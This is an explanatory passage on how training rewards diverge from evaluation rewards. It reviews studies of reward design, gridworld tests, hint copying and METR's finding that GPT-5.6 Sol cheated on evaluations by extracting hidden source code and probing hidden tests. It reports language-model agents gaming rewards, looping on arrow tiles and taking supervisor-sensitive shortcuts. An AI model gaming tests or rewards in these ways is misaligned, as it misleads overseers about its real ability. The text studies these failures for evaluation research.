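The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about how the rewards differ. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The evaluation reward is 2ε for one action and 0 for the other, while the training reward is ε for both. Always choosing the worse action is then optimal for the training reward, but its evaluation return is 2ε / (1 − γ) below the best possible, which equals the bound.

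But the bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. Shaping the corridor's reward with the distance potential changes the reward by about 1 at each step, so the bound exceeds 200 when γ = 0.99. The actual loss is 0, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best.

The derivation assumes that the environment and the agent's information are the same in training and evaluation, so the bound does not cover losses from hiding or moving the goal. For example, if the two rewards are identical, ε and the bound are both 0, but an agent trained with the goal in view may still walk to an empty end and stay there once the goal is hidden. The derivation also assumes that training found the best policy. If the trained policy falls short of the best training return by δ, the bound grows by δ.

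### Checking and adjusting the training reward

Checking whether the two rewards rank behaviours in the same order is often more useful than measuring how much they differ. Knox and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight simple checks for errors in reward design and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. One check is to take two runs where people would agree which is better and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. The corridor reward with +3 for each step closer fails this check because walking straight to the near end earns 4, while shuttling back and forth for 20 steps earns 10 without reaching anything. For a hidden goal, the pairs should include unsuccessful searches. A run that checks an empty room and moves on should earn more than one that stays there.

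*Driving Beyond Privilege* cites a finding by Booth, Knox and colleagues that developers who keep revising a reward with many terms can overfit it to one environment and one learning algorithm.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), automated the adjustment. Their program combines the task's own reward with an extra reward from the designer, for instance as

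r(s, a) = f(s, a) + φ₂ · r_task(s, a) + φ₃ · r_extra(s, a)

where f is a learned correction, and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned weights. Training has two levels. The inner level trains a policy on the combined reward. The outer level measures that policy by the task reward alone and adjusts the weights to improve the result. If the extra reward leads to worse policies, its weight can fall to 0.

Ignoring the extra reward could also satisfy the outer level's objective, even when that reward would speed up learning. The method therefore penalizes high discount factors at the inner level. A low discount factor makes the learner give little weight to later rewards, so it can do well only if the combined reward indicates good actions promptly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues report good results with both helpful and harmful extra rewards. They also prove that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust action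 probabilities directly, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

For a hidden goal, the outer level has to measure the policy with the goal hidden. In the corridor with the goal at the near end in 36% of episodes, a reward of the usual −1 per step minus φ₃ times the distance leads to the slower search order if φ₃ is above 0.25, which the outer level can correct by lowering φ₃. If it measured the policy with the goal visible, the agent would walk straight to the goal whatever the value of φ₃, and the outer level would not correct the error.

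The outer level also needs occasional successes, because it cannot compare weights if the task reward is always 0. Once a program has used the evaluation reward to choose weights, a good score in the same environments is weaker evidence that the policy works, so the developer needs new environments for the final test.

### A dense-reward teacher and a sparse-reward student

In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon tried to get the benefit of a dense reward without letting it decide how the final policy behaves. They first trained a teacher in a driving simulator with a dense reward for things like staying in the lane, keeping a suitable speed and making progress. The teacher learned a policy and a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. They then froze the teacher and trained a student on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The training objective pulled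 the student's world model towards the teacher's, but the student never copied the teacher's actions or value estimates.

Both agents saw the same overhead images, so the student had all the information the teacher had. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The relabelling agent replaces the goals in past runs with new ones, much as Packer and colleagues did.

| Agent | Lane following, familiar routes | Lane following, unseen routes | Overtaking, familiar routes | Overtaking, unseen routes |
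|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.51% | 40.30% | 95.29% | 0.23% |
| Sparse reward alone | 0% | 1.17% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse reward with relabelling | 66.34% | 45.52% | 1.06% | 0.34% |
| Student with the teacher's world model | 92.48% | 49.52% | 93.15% | 6.17% |

The sparse reward was almost useless alone but worked well once the student could use the teacher's world model. In lane following, the student beat the teacher by 23 points on familiar routes and 9 on unseen ones, as one would expect if the dense reward encouraged something slightly different from finishing the route. However, the student was also trained to match the teacher's world model, so the change of reward may not explain the whole gain.

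The paper's headline figure is a 27-fold improvement in overtaking on unseen routes, from the teacher's 0.23% to the student's 6.17%. The absolute gain is 5.9 percentage points, and the student still failed about 94% of the time. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the teacher's rate, which had a standard deviation of 0.22 points across training runs. If that rate had been one standard deviation higher, the same student result would have been a 14-fold gain.

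The dense reward alone cannot explain the teacher's failure either. The teacher's success rate fell from 95.29% to 0.23% when only the routes changed, and the student's fell nearly as far. Both had mostly learned to overtake on the routes they trained on.

The paper's definition of overtaking success is also unclear. In one place it means completing a full overtake without a collision, and in another it means reaching the goal region without a collision or serious infraction. The teacher reportedly succeeded in 95.29% of episodes on familiar routes but completed a full overtake in only 71.24%, so some of its successes must have been runs that reached the end without a full overtake. The student completed full overtakes more often than the teacher, in 93.28% of episodes on familiar routes and in 11.03% against the teacher's 0.68% on unseen routes. The paper concludes that transferring the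 world model works better than copying actions or values, but its tables contain no results for agents that copied actions or values.

As in the navigation case, the study changes the reward, but unlike in that case, the observations stay the same. A search agent could similarly train its world model to match a teacher's model of how rooms and doors work, while learning where to look from a sparse reward. The study doesn't test whether that would help, because neither driving task requires the agent to find anything.

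### Ordinary rewards and hidden scores in small text worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents nine small environments for studying this kind of mismatch. In five, the environment calculates an ordinary reward and a separate performance score that the agent never receives. In the other four, the reward and the score are the same, and the agent's difficulty is behaving well under risk or changed conditions.

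In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the environments for language models by presenting the grids as text. They first tested four models without further training. The prompt included the grid, the model's symbol and the available actions, but not the objective. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The results below are a selection.

| Environment | Model | Ordinary reward | Hidden score |
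|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that reduces the ordinary reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. This looks more like a tendency to take short routes than exploitation of the supervisor's absence, so the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense.

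Reading the individual runs changed the interpretation of other scores. Boat Race rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. This was not apparent from the scores, since its hidden score was higher than its ordinary reward. In Safe Interruptibility, where a tile may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting, but it had walked into the tile because it mistook it for an item to collect.

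To test whether models score poorly because they don't know what they are supposed to do, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached without being told. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so missing information clearly mattered for the weaker one.

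They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the ordinary reward. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that earned more than the others. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum, with no comparable gap between the two measures. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model earned an ordinary reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 in Absent Supervisor, although the researchers had to stop that run before it fully converged. In Boat Race, the two larger models learned to loop on one arrow tile, earning an ordinary reward of about 22 and a hidden score close to 0.

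Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models immediately found a rewarding habit and never tried the safe alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the habit. A longer history, credit for individual steps and a moderate bonus for randomness did not prevent it. A larger randomness bonus made the models incoherent.

The reward explains at least part of the result. More exploration might teach an agent to take the safe route when the supervisor is present, but the shortcut still earns more training reward when the supervisor is away. In Boat Race, the untrained model that drove full laps earned 24.07, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by looping. Those figures come from different models and experiments, but they suggest that the ordinary reward hardly distinguishes a lap from a loop. The looping is much like the corridor agent's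 shuttling, and fixing either requires a different reward.

In Island Navigation, the ordinary reward and hidden score are the same, but the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They received fewer step penalties by drowning quickly than by wandering without finding the goal. A developer who trains a search with −1 per step therefore has to make the penalty for a fall, collision or other failure that ends the episode larger than the total penalty for searching until time runs out.

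A hidden score can be very simple. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the gridworlds. In one of them, an item gives +5 but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, and the hidden score just subtracts the 5. Someone training a search agent could likewise keep a bonus for visiting new rooms in the training reward and subtract it from the score used to judge the policy.

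These tests only loosely resemble the hidden-goal problem in the information they withhold. The models could see the whole grid but had no description of which outcome counted.

### Answers copied from a hint

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt that it could exploit. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. The hint works like a visible goal location, and replacing it is the same test as giving a navigation agent a false location. The failure shows that the model relies on information it will not have later, even though its answers earned the training reward.

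### Correct labels and the wrong habits

Even if a developer rewards only good outcomes, training can still reinforce an unwanted habit. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

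1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add such exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They discarded the hacks, checked the rest with another model and by hand, and kept 146 honest answers along with their reasoning.
3. They trained the model on those answers, but without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems from the same set, the retrained model hacked more often than the baseline. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training reduced hacking. Although the final answers were honest, the model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this attention to the tests, which led to more hacking later.

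Results were more mixed in other models. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

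*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also describes the training and test problems as coming from the same distribution, which would distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation. A reader objected in the comments that discarding hacks in training but not in testing is a change of distribution. That seems right about the distribution of answers, even if the distribution of problems did not change.

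The closest navigation example is the corridor student, which copies a teacher that can see the goal. All the teacher's runs are real successes, but the student never learns from them to turn back when it reaches an empty end. In both cases, information used to produce the training data still affects behaviour after that information is no longer available. The comparison is limited because the language model learned from written reasoning and was not searching for anything.

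Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure. They generate answers with prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then reinforce those answers under prompts that tolerate it. They want the model to keep behaving well in situations that would otherwise allow bad behaviour.

The post also points out that people use "reward hacking" in two senses. Some mean exploiting a faulty training reward, and others mean any shortcut that looks like something a faulty reward would reinforce. In the looser sense, a policy can hack even when the training reward isn't at fault, so a developer can't tell from the label alone what to repair. The label also doesn't show that the model aims for what a grader prefers, which the reward-seeking tests of Højmark and colleagues measure.

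### When the evaluation reward is in doubt

So far, the evaluation reward has been a fixed standard, but sometimes it is unclear how to score a run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

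METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
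|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

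The same scoring problem can arise with a search agent, although METR measured a finished model and did not compare training rewards. Suppose the agent finds the goal by searching in 60 of 100 episodes, reads its location from a file the simulator left readable in another 20, and fails in the last 20. Its success rate is 60% if the developer counts reading the file as cheating, 75% if those episodes are discarded, and 80% if reading the file is allowed. Only the 60% figure measures how often the agent found the goal by searching. If the deployed agent will have no such file, the developer should block access to it and rerun those 20 episodes.

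### What to report before accepting a policy

The score that should decide acceptance is the evaluation reward with the goal hidden, in environments that played no part in training or tuning. The developer should set the required score before running the test. The other results help to explain a failure, and they allow someone else to check whether a success will carry over to a new setting. A useful report contains:

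1. Both rewards in full, including step costs, time limits, and what a failed search or early exit earns. It should also state which reward, if any, the policy received as an input.
2. All four scores from the two-by-two evaluation, for the usual placements and for new ones.
3. Reference scores from a random agent, a program that goes to the usual place and stops, and the best blind search available. If nobody can calculate the best blind search, the report should say what stands in for it.
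4. The number of training runs and test episodes, with the spread between runs. A policy that succeeds 0.23% of the time will do so only about twice in 1,000 episodes, so a ratio based on such a rate needs the raw figures beside it.
5. One definition of success, together with the results under any other reasonable way of scoring disputed runs. If no cheating appears in 100 independent episodes, the true rate could still be about 3%.
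6. A sample of complete runs, chosen at random from both successes and failures, with a person's account of what the agent did. This is how a developer would notice an agent that loops beside a reward, or one that succeeds by mistake.
7. Every use of the evaluation reward before the final test, such as choosing reward weights or picking the best of several training runs.
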